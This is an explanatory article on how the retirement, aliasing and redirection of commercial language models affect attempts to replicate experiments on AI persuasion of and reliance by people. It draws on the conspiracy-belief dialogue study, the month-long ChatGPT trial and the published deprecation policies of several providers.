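# Replicating studies of AI influence on people when the models are retired or changed

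## Persuasion and reliance experiments, and the model inside them

Studies of AI influence measure whether contact with an AI system leads people to change their minds, follow its advice, or come to need its company. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce human-like text. The model usually belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which runs it on its own servers, alters it from time to time and eventually withdraws it. This complicates replication, which means running an experiment again to find out whether its result holds. A later team can recruit new participants and copy the questionnaire word for word, but it may not be able to get the same model.

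The evidence comes from persuasion experiments and reliance experiments. A persuasion experiment is a randomised study of how far contact with an AI changes participants' beliefs or preferences. A reliance experiment measures how far people follow, trust or come to depend on an AI's answers or company.

### One persuasion experiment, step by step

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked whether a language model could talk people out of conspiracy theories. They suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were generic, whereas a language model can answer the particular evidence each believer has. Popular accounts in psychology gave some reason to doubt this, because they trace conspiracy beliefs to needs for control, certainty or a sense of being special. If those accounts are right, facts should do little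 to change the beliefs.

Participants were Americans recruited online. Each described in their own words a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had led them to believe it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers excluded people who had not named a genuine conspiracy theory, who rated theirs below 50, or whose view the model had summarised wrongly. They report 2,190 believers across their two main studies.

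Participants were then randomly assigned a conversation topic. In the first study, 60% (the treatment group) discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and the other 40% talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. For the treatment group, the model was instructed to persuade the person "very effectively" and was given the theory, the person's stated reasons and their rating. The three rounds of messages took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants then rated the same sentence again.

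People's ratings can change simply because they are asked twice, and a pleasant chat might soften them too. The control group also rated twice and had a chat, about cats or firefighters, so subtracting its change removes any change from either cause.

In the first study, belief fell by 21.4% in the treatment group and 1.0% in the control group. These percentages, like the "about 20%" in the paper's abstract, are relative to participants' starting belief. Participants started at about 84 out of 100, so belief fell roughly 18 points with treatment and one point without. The percentage-point effect, the difference between treated and control participants on the 0–100 scale, was 16.8 points (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). After the study, 27.4% of treated participants were below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls.

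Costello and colleagues surveyed the first study's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change from the ratings people gave right after the conversation. About a third had dropped out by the two-month survey, but the dropout rate was nearly the same in both groups. The treated participants who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed.

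The treatment was a particular model with particular instructions. Each participant read a different text, which the model wrote in reply to them, so there was no fixed text like the leaflet in an ordinary survey experiment. The conversations can still be described in general terms. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from sample conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model offered evidence-based alternative explanations "extensively" in 83% of conversations, though that count comes from GPT-4 Turbo itself and the researchers did not systematically validate it.

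The researchers do name the exact model. The first study, in January 2024, used gpt-4-1106-preview, and the second, in February and March, used gpt-4-0125-preview. The name "GPT-4 Turbo" covers both of these snapshots, or fixed versions of a model. OpenAI later scheduled both for shutdown, according to its *Deprecations* page. The second study found a smaller effect, 12.3 points, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the snapshot because the researchers had also dropped an opening questionnaire, reworded the question about conspiracy theories and stopped participants from pasting text. They list their use of a closed commercial model as a limitation for replicability, and say they do not know whether other models would do as well.

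### Fixed advice and live chatbots

Reliance experiments take two common forms, and the model plays a very different part in each.

In the simpler form, researchers prepare the AI's advice beforehand and show the same advice to everyone in a group. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Participants made a first allocation, saw an AI-recommended portfolio, and could then revise their allocation. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo, and half saw a conservative one from GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model. Participants did not learn which model produced the advice.

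To measure reliance, Choi and colleagues scored every final portfolio from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). The gap between the two groups' average scores would have been near 0 if everyone had ignored the advice and 1 if everyone had copied it. The gap was about 0.37. Roughly 81% of participants revised their portfolio, and those who did generally moved about halfway toward the advice. A short written rationale made no detectable difference.

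The result compares two particular pieces of advice, and the researchers decline to treat it as a comparison of the two models that supplied the portfolios. Both portfolios were fixed before participants saw anything, so another team could show the same two columns of numbers to new participants without needing anything from OpenAI.

Using fixed answers also avoids the variation that comes from a model's randomness and its sensitivity to small changes of wording. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports an experiment in which 604 people worked through factual questions with ready-made answers, written by GPT-4o but presented as coming from a fictitious system called Theta. The researchers avoided this variation but accepted that they would learn less about how people use a chatbot freely.

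The other form gives people a working chatbot for days or weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from the 981 who completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, and to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Weekly surveys measured, among other things, emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

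People who spent more time with the chatbot each day scored higher on dependence at the end. But they chose how much time to spend, so heavier use may have increased dependence, or dependence may have increased use. The trial compared versions of the chatbot and kinds of conversation, but it had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show how a month of using ChatGPT differs from a month without it.

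Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same trial to examine whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Over the month, the share choosing an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Nearly all of the shift came from the groups assigned to personal or open-ended conversations. The preference for AI barely changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. Because assignment was random, that contrast is better evidence of the conversations' effect than the overall rise.

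Fang and colleagues identify the model in the body of their paper as GPT-4o, with no date, and say their findings are specific to ChatGPT's interface and OpenAI's safety measures at the time. The trial included more than 300,000 messages, and the chatbot's messages depended on much besides the model.

### What stands between the participant and the model

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* that "ChatGPT" can mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o, that each of these exists in several versions, and that even a single version may behave differently depending on how people access it.

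The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers set during training that turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. With a closed model, such as GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, the provider keeps the weights to itself, and everyone else can only send text in and read text out. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, anyone with the hardware can download the weights, store them and run them. Access to the weights also allows experiments that outside researchers can't run on closed models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a study in Britain that enrolled 2,028 people for repeated conversations. The researchers made a model more or less relationship-seeking by intervening in its internal activity.

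Researchers request a closed model by name. Some names identify a dated snapshot, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An undated name, such as gpt-5, is an alias, and the provider can point it to a different snapshot at any time. A forum user replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* pointed out that gpt-4-turbo was an alias for gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09. Anyone replicating Costello and colleagues who took "GPT-4 Turbo" from the abstract and requested gpt-4-turbo would have got a third version, which neither study used.

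Intermediary services can also show one model's name while running another. Make, a service for automating office tasks, told customers in *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026* that its menus might still show some old model names, including both of Costello's snapshots, while GPT-4.1 handled the requests.

Experiments mainly connect participants to a model in one of two ways, through an API or a consumer app. An API (application programming interface) lets a researcher's own program send text to the model and receive the reply. Costello and colleagues used an API from inside a survey page, so participants saw a chat box that the researchers had built. A consumer app comes from the provider, with the provider's interface and settings. Fang and colleagues' participants downloaded the ChatGPT app and signed in to accounts configured for the study.

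The system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Researchers using the API write their own, and it can make a great difference. Costello's treatment and control groups used the same model, but the instructions directed one group's conversations towards conspiracy theories and the other's towards firefighters. The provider may also add instructions, which Feuerriegel and colleagues give as one reason the same model can behave differently in an app and through an API. In the ChatGPT trial, the text group got what Fang and colleagues call the default behaviour, meaning whatever OpenAI had set up at the time, while the voice groups got custom prompts. Four of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and an outside team could not normally count on that sort of access.

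Safety filters are checks that can block or alter a request or reply. They may matter a good deal for persuasion, since Costello and colleagues suspect that a model with looser restrictions could persuade people with falsehoods. A participant may notice a refusal but cannot tell whether it came from a filter or the model's training.

Chance also affects a model's replies. A language model scores each candidate for the next word (strictly the next token, a word or a piece of one), and the software draws from the candidates with probabilities that depend on those scores. The temperature setting controls how even those probabilities are. If candidate *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). With two candidates scored 2 and 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5,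 and practically always near zero. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that replies can vary even at zero because of the hardware, and some models, including GPT-5, no longer let users set a temperature. Costello and colleagues report a temperature of zero for the requests that classified people's statements. Their methods section describes the set-up of the dialogues in detail but gives no temperature for them.

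A model called through a basic API has no memory of earlier requests, so Costello's program sent the earlier messages again in the second and third rounds. Consumer products may carry over material from previous sessions, so by day 28 of a month of daily use, the chatbot could be drawing on different information for every participant.

How much of this a researcher can set, or even see, depends on how they access the model. The table covers closed models. "Visible" means that the researcher can observe and report something but cannot set it.

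| Layer | Through the API | In a consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Hidden |
| Model name | Controlled: the researcher picks a snapshot or an alias | Visible, often only as a product label |
| Snapshot behind an alias | Visible if the provider publishes it | Usually hidden |
| Researcher's system prompt | Controlled | Unavailable or limited, unless the provider helps |
| Provider's added instructions | Hidden | Hidden |
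| Safety filters | Mostly hidden; some refusals are visible | Mostly hidden; some refusals are visible |
| Temperature and similar settings | Controlled, if the model accepts them | Hidden |
| Memory | Controlled, when the researcher's program resends the conversation | Partly visible |
| Servers and hardware | Hidden | Hidden |

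## What it means to replicate such an experiment

Suppose a team doubts Costello and colleagues' finding that a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo lowers belief in a conspiracy theory by about 17 points on a 100-point scale. Replicating the study could mean any of four projects.

The easiest approach is to reanalyse the original participants' ratings, perhaps with different choices about whom to exclude. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, call repeating the same analysis on the same data a test of reproducibility, and running a new analysis on that data a test of robustness. They keep the word "replication" for studies that collect new data. A reanalysis doesn't need the model and can expose a coding error, but it can't show whether other people would respond the same way.

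An exact replication collects new data with the same model, settings, instructions and procedure. A successor-model replication keeps the procedure but uses a newer or different model. The team could also test the same theory by other means, such as paying historians and engineers to write each believer a personal reply without AI.

If an exact replication finds no effect, the original result looks doubtful. A null result with a successor model is harder to interpret, because the new model may argue badly or the original result may have been a fluke. Flukes are not rare in the social and behavioural sciences. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, before chatbots of this kind existed. Their success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across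 thirteen ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3%. So a team whose successor-model replication fails can't assume that the change of model is to blame.

### Why labelling texts is easier to repeat

Much of the advice on replication with language models comes from a different use of them, text annotation, in which a model sorts documents into categories. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, distinguish three checks. A replicability check uses the same model and data, a robustness check uses the same data with a different model, and a reproducibility check uses the same model with different data. Disciplines define these terms differently, and this use of "reproducibility" is close to what Nosek and Errington call replication. Because a model's output varies by chance, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera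 count a replication as successful if it recovers the same distribution of results, even when individual labels differ.

Losing a model does limited damage to a study of document labelling, because the documents stay the same. In the 2026 study *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 language models and human annotators used the same codebooks to label texts from 13 published political science articles. If one of those models becomes unavailable, another can label the same texts, and researchers can see exactly which labels differ.

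A persuasion experiment has no fixed documents, because participants write the text the model responds to during the conversation. A participant who has already changed their mind also can't have that conversation afresh with a different model. Some parts of Costello's study are annotation, though, so another model or a person could go through the transcripts and repeat GPT-4 Turbo's count of the conversations that offered alternative explanations.

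### The argument that a study dies with its model

A pessimist could argue as follows.

1. The treatment in such an experiment is the behaviour of a particular model.
2. To replicate the experiment, researchers must give new participants the same treatment.
3. Once the model is gone, nobody can produce that behaviour.

If all of this is true, nobody can replicate the study after the model's retirement. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) similarly worry that software engineering studies nobody can reproduce will become dated snapshots of what the technology could do. They looked at 18 published studies that used OpenAI models and seemed to come with usable materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and they could not fully reproduce any of the five. But those studies measured how well a model did a programming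 task, whereas a persuasion experiment measures what happens to people.

Researchers can still reproduce the AI's behaviour if they have a stored open-weight model or if the advice was fixed, as with Choi and colleagues' portfolios. Only the provider could bring back a retired closed model, and only if it kept the weights.

Having the model's weights may not be enough to replicate a study either. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) describes people who talked for a month to a companion chatbot called Day. After a technical reset, Day switched gender and forgot everything about one participant, who felt she had lost her "bestie". To give people the same treatment in a study like this, a later team would need the software that managed the chatbot's memory as well as the model.

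The treatment in Costello's study was the model's tendency to reply in certain ways to whatever a person wrote, rather than the specific text it produced. A second run would have produced different text, even with the same people. Another model might share the part of that tendency that changes minds, such as supplying accurate evidence against the person's stated reasons.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) argue in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* that when a model delivers a treatment to human participants, researchers are trying to learn about the human experience or causal process, and the model is a means of producing it. Researchers therefore have to check that the model produced the treatment they intended. If that's right, a replication could use any model that passes this check.

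VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give a precise way to state what this requires. Their example is surgery. If surgeons differ in skill, a patient's outcome depends on who operates, so "the effect of surgery" is ambiguous. They write *Y*(*a*, *k*) for the outcome a person would have under treatment *a* in version *k*. Here, *a* could be a conversation that rebuts the person's theory, and *k* the model that conducts it. The choice of model makes no difference if, for every person and every pair of models *k* and *k′*,

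*Y*(*a*, *k*) = *Y*(*a*, *k′*).

If this holds, researchers lose nothing when one model is retired, because another can give the same treatment. To replicate an average effect, the two sides need only be equal on average. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that the condition can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For instance, two models might lower belief equally, while one leaves people much more trusting of AI.

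When the condition fails, researchers can still ask about the effect of one version, or about the average effect over the versions people get. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs the average, as does a regulator who wants to know how chatbots in general affect the public.

Two treatments with the same factual content may not be equivalent. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) discusses an experiment by Corbett and Tangen that compared a personalised AI dialogue with a neutral AI conversation and a textbook refutation. At first, the personalised dialogue did better than both. After two months, its lead over the textbook refutation was no longer statistically significant, although the analysis didn't detect a change in the size of that lead. The early lead suggests that tailoring or conversation adds something to a standard refutation, and models may differ in how well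 they tailor or converse.

Some researchers compare the models' outputs directly. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how vulnerable people are when they use AI agents, compared six models and found that their outputs were close in meaning, with an average similarity score of 0.80 against a human-level ceiling of about 0.83. The researchers concluded that their main findings reflected the users rather than the quirks of one model. This would be a weak check for a persuasion experiment, because the comparison covered only harmless scenarios and two replies can mean much the same while one is far more convincing. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that findings from GPT-4 don't automatically carry over to Llama or Claude, because differences in design and training can make similar-looking models behave differently.

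A replication does not have to give the same treatment as the original study under Nosek and Errington's definition. They define a replication as a study for which any outcome would be evidence about the earlier claim, so that success raises confidence in the claim and failure lowers it. They call the usual definition, repeating a study's procedure to see whether the finding recurs, "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect". They say that no replication is ever exact, since the participants and the occasion always differ, so researchers always need some theory of which differences matter. (An "exact replication" here is exact only about the model and the procedure.)

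Many successor-model studies would probably fail Nosek and Errington's test for a replication. A team that would count a success as confirmation but blame a failure on the new model is testing how far the finding generalises. To run a replication, the team could specify beforehand what the new model has to do, such as give specific and accurate counter-evidence in most conversations. If the model does that and participants' beliefs still don't change, the team would have to accept the result as evidence against the original claim.

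### One model is a sample of one

Psychologists had a version of this problem long before chatbots. They show participants a few faces or stories, then draw conclusions about the whole category those items are supposed to represent. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that ignoring the variation between items can seriously bias the results. They recommend treating the items as a sample of those the researchers might have used, just as the participants are a sample of people. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, add that failing to sample stimuli can leave it unclear what the experiment tested, since an effect may come from a peculiarity of one item.

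An experiment that uses one model has a sample of one. Suppose the effects of comparable models vary around their average with a standard deviation of *τ*, and the study's ordinary standard error is *s*. If researchers divide the same participants among *m* models, the standard error for the effect of the average model is roughly

√(*s*² + *τ*²/*m*).

The confidence interval in Costello's first study implies that *s* is about 1.5 points. If *τ* were 4 points (an invented number, because a study of one model gives no information about *τ*), the standard error for the average model would be about 4.3. The 95% interval for the average model would then run from about 8 to 25 points, compared with 14 to 20 for GPT-4 Turbo. Recruiting a million more people would bring *s* close to zero but leave the standard error at about 4. Dividing the original participants among four models would reduce the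 standard error to 2.5.

Westfall, Judd and Kenny (2015), in *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*, conclude that a replication should use new but comparable stimuli as well as new participants. They cite research on the "risky shift", a supposed tendency of groups to take bigger risks than individuals. Nearly all of that research used one set of stimuli, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

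By this reasoning, using the original model again can be a weakness, because the replication keeps that model's peculiarities. Westfall and colleagues also discuss keeping the original stimuli and adding new ones. For AI experiments, that would mean running the old model alongside several others, which is possible only while the old one still exists.

Comparing models to stimuli has limits because companies train models on overlapping text and often develop new models from earlier ones. Four models from one company may therefore add little more information than one.

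### What each kind of claim needs

What a replication has to keep depends on what the researchers want to claim.

Researchers may claim only that an effect can occur, for example that a conversation with an AI can substantially lower belief in a conspiracy theory. One sound experiment is enough to establish this, and the model's retirement doesn't undo it. Argyle and colleagues similarly say that a single success shows that models can do something, but a single failure doesn't show that they can't. A replication needs new participants and a model that is capable enough. The claim can survive if one successor fails to produce the effect, but if several capable models fail, the original result starts to look like a fluke.

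A claim about how strongly a named product influences people is much harder to replicate. "GPT-4 Turbo lowers belief by 17 points" is a claim about GPT-4 Turbo, so a replication needs the same snapshot with the same instructions and settings. For a consumer product, such as the ChatGPT app in Fang and colleagues' trial, it also needs the same app. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating any single study as information about "a specific configuration", not about AI in general. Once the model is retired, nobody outside the company can check the number with new participants. That may not matter much if nobody uses the product any more, but it could matter a great deal to a court deciding whether a withdrawn chatbot harmed its users.

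Other claims are about why persuasion works. To test whether using facts makes a model more persuasive, researchers can tell it to use facts with one randomly chosen group and to argue without them with another. Both groups talk to the same model, so a newer model will do if it can follow both sets of instructions. The researchers would have to read the transcripts, because a model told to avoid facts might also write shorter replies or sound less confident. Testing this sort of claim on a different model can be better than using the original. If removing the facts weakens persuasion in several models, the result is less likely to come from an oddity of one of them.

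Finally, researchers may want to know how influence changes from one generation of models to the next. Results from 2024 and 2029 come from different people at different times, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the model. To do that, researchers can randomly assign people in the same year to the old model or the new one, but only if the old model is still available. Retirement probably harms this kind of research for the longest time, because people will still care about the trend long after they have stopped caring about any particular old model.

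### The same weights, five years later

Suppose OpenAI kept the weights of gpt-4-1106-preview, the snapshot used in Costello's first study, and let a team run the study again in January 2029. The team uses the same instructions and questionnaire, and recruits a new group of Americans online in the same way. Would this be the same experiment?

The participants would have had five more years of experience with AI. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) suggests that much less experience can change what people know about it. People who played the part of a language model in training scored 55.2 on a measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in the control group, though this doesn't show that they had become harder to persuade. The old model might also seem clumsy to people who are used to better ones.

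Some participants might have argued about their theory with a chatbot before joining the study. Those who still believed it would then include more people whom a chatbot had already failed to persuade. *Principles and Guidelines* describes interviews by Paskov and colleagues with 16 people who had run trials of AI's effect on human performance. The interviewees also had recurring problems with changing models and shifting baselines among users.

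The issues would also have changed. A model trained in 2023 has no information about a conspiracy theory that began in 2028, so it might reply with generalities where the original participants got specific evidence. Angermeir and colleagues note that older models may give less relevant information on fast-changing topics. By then, some people on the survey panel would also have taken part in many AI studies or read about this one.

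Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, uses the term "temporal validity" for the general problem of whether a finding still holds at a later time. He separates two assumptions that researchers tend to make without saying so: that the effect on each type of person stays the same, and that the mix of people stays the same.

If only the mix of people changes, researchers can reweight the old results. Suppose the conversation lowers belief by 20 points among people who rarely use AI and by 10 points among daily users. If the share of rare users falls from 80% to 30%, the average effect falls from 18 points to 13. Reweighting doesn't help when the effects within groups change, or when a new type of person appears. Munger's example is the smartphone, which changed how government censorship worked. Earlier studies of censorship could not have taken it into account. Similarly, Costello's data from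 2024 contain nobody who had used ChatGPT for five years.

Munger thinks this especially affects research on online behaviour, and he recommends repeating studies often and doing more descriptive work. A commenter on Mark Rubin's blog quotes a 2026 paper in which Munger calls an experiment more "contained" if researchers can finish it before what they are studying is likely to change. By that definition, a study of an eight-minute conversation is more contained than a study of a month's chatbot use, because the provider may update the chatbot during the month.

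Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, question some of Munger's premises. They think his conclusions may be too pessimistic about research in practice, and they emphasise microfoundations, or accounts of how individuals behave. This emphasis seems right, though incomplete. If researchers knew why a conversation changes someone's mind, they would have a better idea of which changes since 2024 matter.

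Researchers sometimes learn only afterwards which conditions an experiment depends on. Nosek and Errington describe Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which suggested that nerves send signals by releasing chemicals. Later attempts to repeat it, including his own, failed. Much later, researchers realised that he had used winter frogs, and that the effect is far harder to see in summer ones. Similarly, if a model with its original weights failed to persuade people in 2029, the reason might be that those people differed from the participants in the original study.

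The old weights would still be very useful. Suppose the old model lowered belief by 17 points in 2024 but lowers it by only 9 in 2029, while a new model tested alongside it lowers it by 12. Someone who saw only the 17-point and 12-point results might conclude that models had become less persuasive. The old model's 2029 result shows that the new model is 3 points stronger with the people of 2029, and that the old model's 8-point drop came from something other than its weights.

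## When the model is retired

OpenAI has shut down both GPT-4 Turbo snapshots that Costello and colleagues used to study conspiracy beliefs. Providers routinely withdraw models, mostly on published schedules, and a closed model's schedule determines how long other researchers have to attempt an exact replication.

### OpenAI's rules

Every model in OpenAI's API is active, deprecated or shut down. An active model accepts requests, and OpenAI has announced no plan to withdraw it. A deprecated model also accepts requests but has a shutdown date, after which the standard API rejects them. Researchers can therefore replicate a study on a deprecated model if they finish before that date.

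How much notice OpenAI gives before retiring a model depends on the type of model. It promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, such as those adapted for chat or programming. It may withdraw preview models, which have "preview" in their names, at much shorter notice, such as two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a deprecated model, so a team that finished its fieldwork two years earlier probably won't hear about the shutdown unless someone checks the website.

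Both of Costello's snapshots were previews, so under these rules two weeks' notice would have been enough. The rules are recent, though. In November 2025 the deprecation page of OpenAI still set no minimum for any model. In practice the company gave six months, announcing in September 2025 that the two snapshots would go on 26 March 2026. (Elsewhere on its page, OpenAI gives 23 October 2026 for the snapshot from the first study, but that date has passed too.)

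OpenAI appears to have given less than its own six-month minimum notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026 it announced that both would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI gave no reason on the page. Neither model is a preview or resembles the specialised variants that OpenAI lists as examples. The company had given six months' notice earlier in the year for an older GPT-4o snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, and did the same for GPT-5.1, whose retirement it announced two weeks before GPT-4o's. OpenAI may have used its exception for safety or compliance, or it may classify the models in a way that outsiders can't see. Either way, a research team that had relied on the published minimum lost three months.

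OpenAI tells developers that they can sometimes keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, which is computing power reserved for one customer. They have to ask the sales team, and OpenAI's page about this gives no price. A university group that needs a few thousand eight-minute conversations probably couldn't afford it, but a regulator investigating a withdrawn product might think it worth the price.

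### Codex in 2023

*OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) describes how OpenAI gave researchers three days' notice in March 2023 that it would end support for Codex, a model that wrote computer code. The article reports that 96 computer-science preprints had "Codex" in their abstracts and calls this a likely undercount.

After criticism, OpenAI said that researchers could apply to keep using Codex. The article objected that OpenAI alone would decide who counted as a researcher, and that access would last only for an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI's deprecation page lists one Codex model, code-davinci-002, a second time, among the models shut down on 4 January 2024, so some people may have kept access until then.

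The article was also pessimistic about newer models, because OpenAI was then promising to maintain snapshots for only three months. OpenAI ended up keeping the first GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-0314, running for three years, from March 2023 (the month it withdrew Codex) until March 2026. But nobody planning a replication in 2023 could have counted on that.

### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic promises less notice than OpenAI. Its *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and requests to a model fail once it is retired. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.1, from 5 June to 5 August 2026, and retired it exactly a year after the date in its name. Researchers can plan around the earliest possible retirement date that Anthropic gives for each active model, which is usually a year after release.

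Sixty days is enough to repeat a study like Costello's if the team already has its funding, ethics approval and software. Only the conversations need the model, so the follow-up surveys can happen after it is retired. A 28-day trial like Fang and colleagues' would be much harder to fit in, because it would leave the team about a month for everything else, including recruitment.

Google offers its models through two services with different retirement rules. Google Cloud, its service for businesses, announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. It stops accepting new users for the model a month before that date, and after retirement a request typically returns an error. Both versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly one year.

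The rule about new users is a particular problem for replication because an independent team is often a new user. OpenAI applied the same kind of rule for longer, restricting gpt-4-0314 to existing users from January 2024, more than two years before its shutdown. During that time, an independent team might have had no access to the model, even though the original team could have run its study again.

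On its other service, the Gemini API, Google has started redirecting requests for some retired models to newer ones. Google's *Gemini deprecations* defines a shutdown as turning a model off completely. But according to Google's release notes, requests for gemini-3.7-flash have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 8 October 2026. The older model lasted eight weeks from its release on 13 August.

On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 family to existing users but said that the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. According to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects companies' announcements, Google deprecated gemini-2.5-pro and gemini-2.5-flash on 2 November and began redirecting requests on 1 December. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October as its most capable model, follows on 15 December.

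Redirection is worse for an experimenter than an error message. An error would stop the experiment, but a redirected request for gemini-2.5-pro gets a fluent reply from gemini-3.8-flash, so the experiment continues on a different model. A team that missed the announcement could test the successor model and publish the result as an exact replication.

The same model can also have different retirement dates on different platforms. Amazon and Google sell access to Claude models through their own services, and Anthropic warns that both companies set their own retirement schedules. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user asked why one Google service listed a retirement date of 20 October 2026 for that model while the other had announced none. A team that finds a model gone from one platform should therefore check others, although the provider's added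 instructions and filters may differ there.

Companies retire settings and interfaces as well as models. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API rejects any request that specifies a temperature. OpenAI scheduled its Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots on its models, to shut down in August 2026. A team repeating a study that used that interface would have to rewrite the software even if the model were still running.

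### Which studies still have their models

Model retirement can quickly affect new research, as the largest of the persuasion experiments shows. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in Britain talk about political issues with one of 19 models. Some were open-weight models, and others were closed models from OpenAI and xAI. The paper gives dates for two versions of GPT-4o, which differed in how persuasive they were.

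The table lists OpenAI models from this and earlier studies. "Available" means an ordinary customer could still use the model on 5 December 2026.

| Study | Model | Published | Withdrawal | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, first study | gpt-4-1106-preview | 2024 | 26 March or 23 October 2026 | No |
| Costello and colleagues, second study | gpt-4-0125-preview | 2024 | 26 March 2026 | No |
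| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app, snapshot not named | 2025 | 13 February 2026 | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4.5 | July 2025 | 14 July 2025 | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o of 27 March 2025 | July 2025 | 17 February 2026 | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | GPT-4o of 6 August 2024 | July 2025 | 14 January 2027 | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, fixed portfolios | 2026 | Irrelevant to a rerun | Not needed |
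| *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* | GPT-4o, ready-made answers | 2025 | Irrelevant to a rerun | Not needed |

Six of these models or versions held live conversations with participants. Only one of the six still accepts requests, and it is due to be retired in less than six weeks. The retirements do not affect the two studies that used fixed text.

OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5 on 14 July 2025, and the preprint of the study that tested it appeared on 18 July, so readers could not repeat the GPT-4.5 conversations through the standard API. The researchers described GPT-4.5 as one of the most advanced models available in May 2025, but OpenAI had already announced its retirement on 14 April.

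OpenAI offered the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to developers under the undated name chatgpt-4o-latest and planned to release a dated version. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI never released one, and that the newest fixed snapshot of GPT-4o is still the one from November 2024. When OpenAI withdrew chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026, developers could no longer request the March version.

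Fang's trial can be replicated a little more closely than its row suggests. GPT-4o is no longer in the ChatGPT app, but two of its dated snapshots remain in the API until January. A team could build its own chat app around one of them, which would preserve something close to the original model but not the original app.

### Model lifetimes and publication times

Costello and colleagues published within a year of their fieldwork, and other teams then had more than a year to use the same model snapshots. Hackenburg and colleagues published just as quickly by the standards of social science, but GPT-4.5 had become unavailable to other teams four days earlier.

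The older a model is when fieldwork starts, the less time other researchers have to replicate the study before the model is retired. Suppose a model lasts twelve months, as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. A team begins three months after its release, collects data for two months and takes four more to write a preprint. (This timeline is invented, but it is not slow.) Other researchers then have three months to read the preprint, get funding and ethics approval, and repeat the study. If they wait another six months for the peer-reviewed article, the model will have been retired three months earlier.

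Lifetimes vary widely around that figure. Judging by the date in its name, GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026, and the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o will have lasted 29. At the other extreme, gemini-3.7-flash has a lifetime of eight weeks. Google could easily retire one of its short-lived models before a study of it has finished collecting data.

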